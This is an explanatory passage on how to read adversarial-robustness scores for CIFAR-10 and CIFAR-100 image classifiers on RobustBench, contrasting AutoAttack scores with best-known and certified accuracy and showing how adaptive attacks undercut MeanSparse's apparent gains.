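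The rule can go wrong when the established model resists the standard attacks better than it resists others. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, adds a block based on differential equations to a simpler, adversarially trained network. At 8/255, AutoAttack left the combined model with 71.28% accuracy and the simpler network with 66.58%, so a tester using the rule at that radius would have rejected the simpler network. Adversarial examples made for the simpler network then reduced the combined model's accuracy to 64.20%, below the simpler network's lowest known accuracy of 66.56%, though this new order is also unproved. The rule is safest when the gap is large and several kinds of attack have tested the established model.

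The same leaderboard contains two networks whose order is settled. A five-layer network trained for verification has a proved robust accuracy of at least 32.24% at 8/255, and attacks have reduced its measured accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. A much larger network, trained with bilateral adversarial training, has a robust accuracy of at most 29.35%. If the certificates are correct, no future attack can put the larger network ahead on these test images at this radius.

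On unchanged images, the larger network is right 92.80% of the time and the small one 44.73%. Their true curves must therefore cross somewhere between 0 and 8/255.

### What a leaderboard score claims

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which examines how robustness depends on model size and on the amount and quality of training data.

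The model misclassifies 6.32% of the test images without any attack, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 19.97%. The score of 73.71% is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on this test set, in this norm and at this radius. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so extending the score to new images of the same kind adds a sampling error of about ±0.9 points.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts results from stronger or adaptive attacks, and it records the lowest accuracy found as the "best known" value. The difference between the AutoAttack and best known values matters for MeanSparse, an operator that developers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The table shows three networks with and without MeanSparse, including one from the CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

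| Network | Without MeanSparse, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to improve the accuracy of all three networks. But APGD combined with BPDA, which replaces the operator's gradient with a usable one, lowers each network's accuracy below that of the original, so the AutoAttack results are no longer evidence that MeanSparse helps. The table doesn't prove that MeanSparse does harm, because the original networks could also lose accuracy to new attacks.

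Anyone quoting a score should therefore say whether it is the AutoAttack score or the best known accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the MeanSparse version of WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but the model comes second by best known accuracy.

Bunzel also measured accuracy on unchanged images, where the 98 robust models averaged 87.49%, about 7.6 points less than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. A user who expects few attacks may lose more from those extra errors than they gain from robustness at 8/255, so robust accuracy is best read alongside accuracy on unchanged images.
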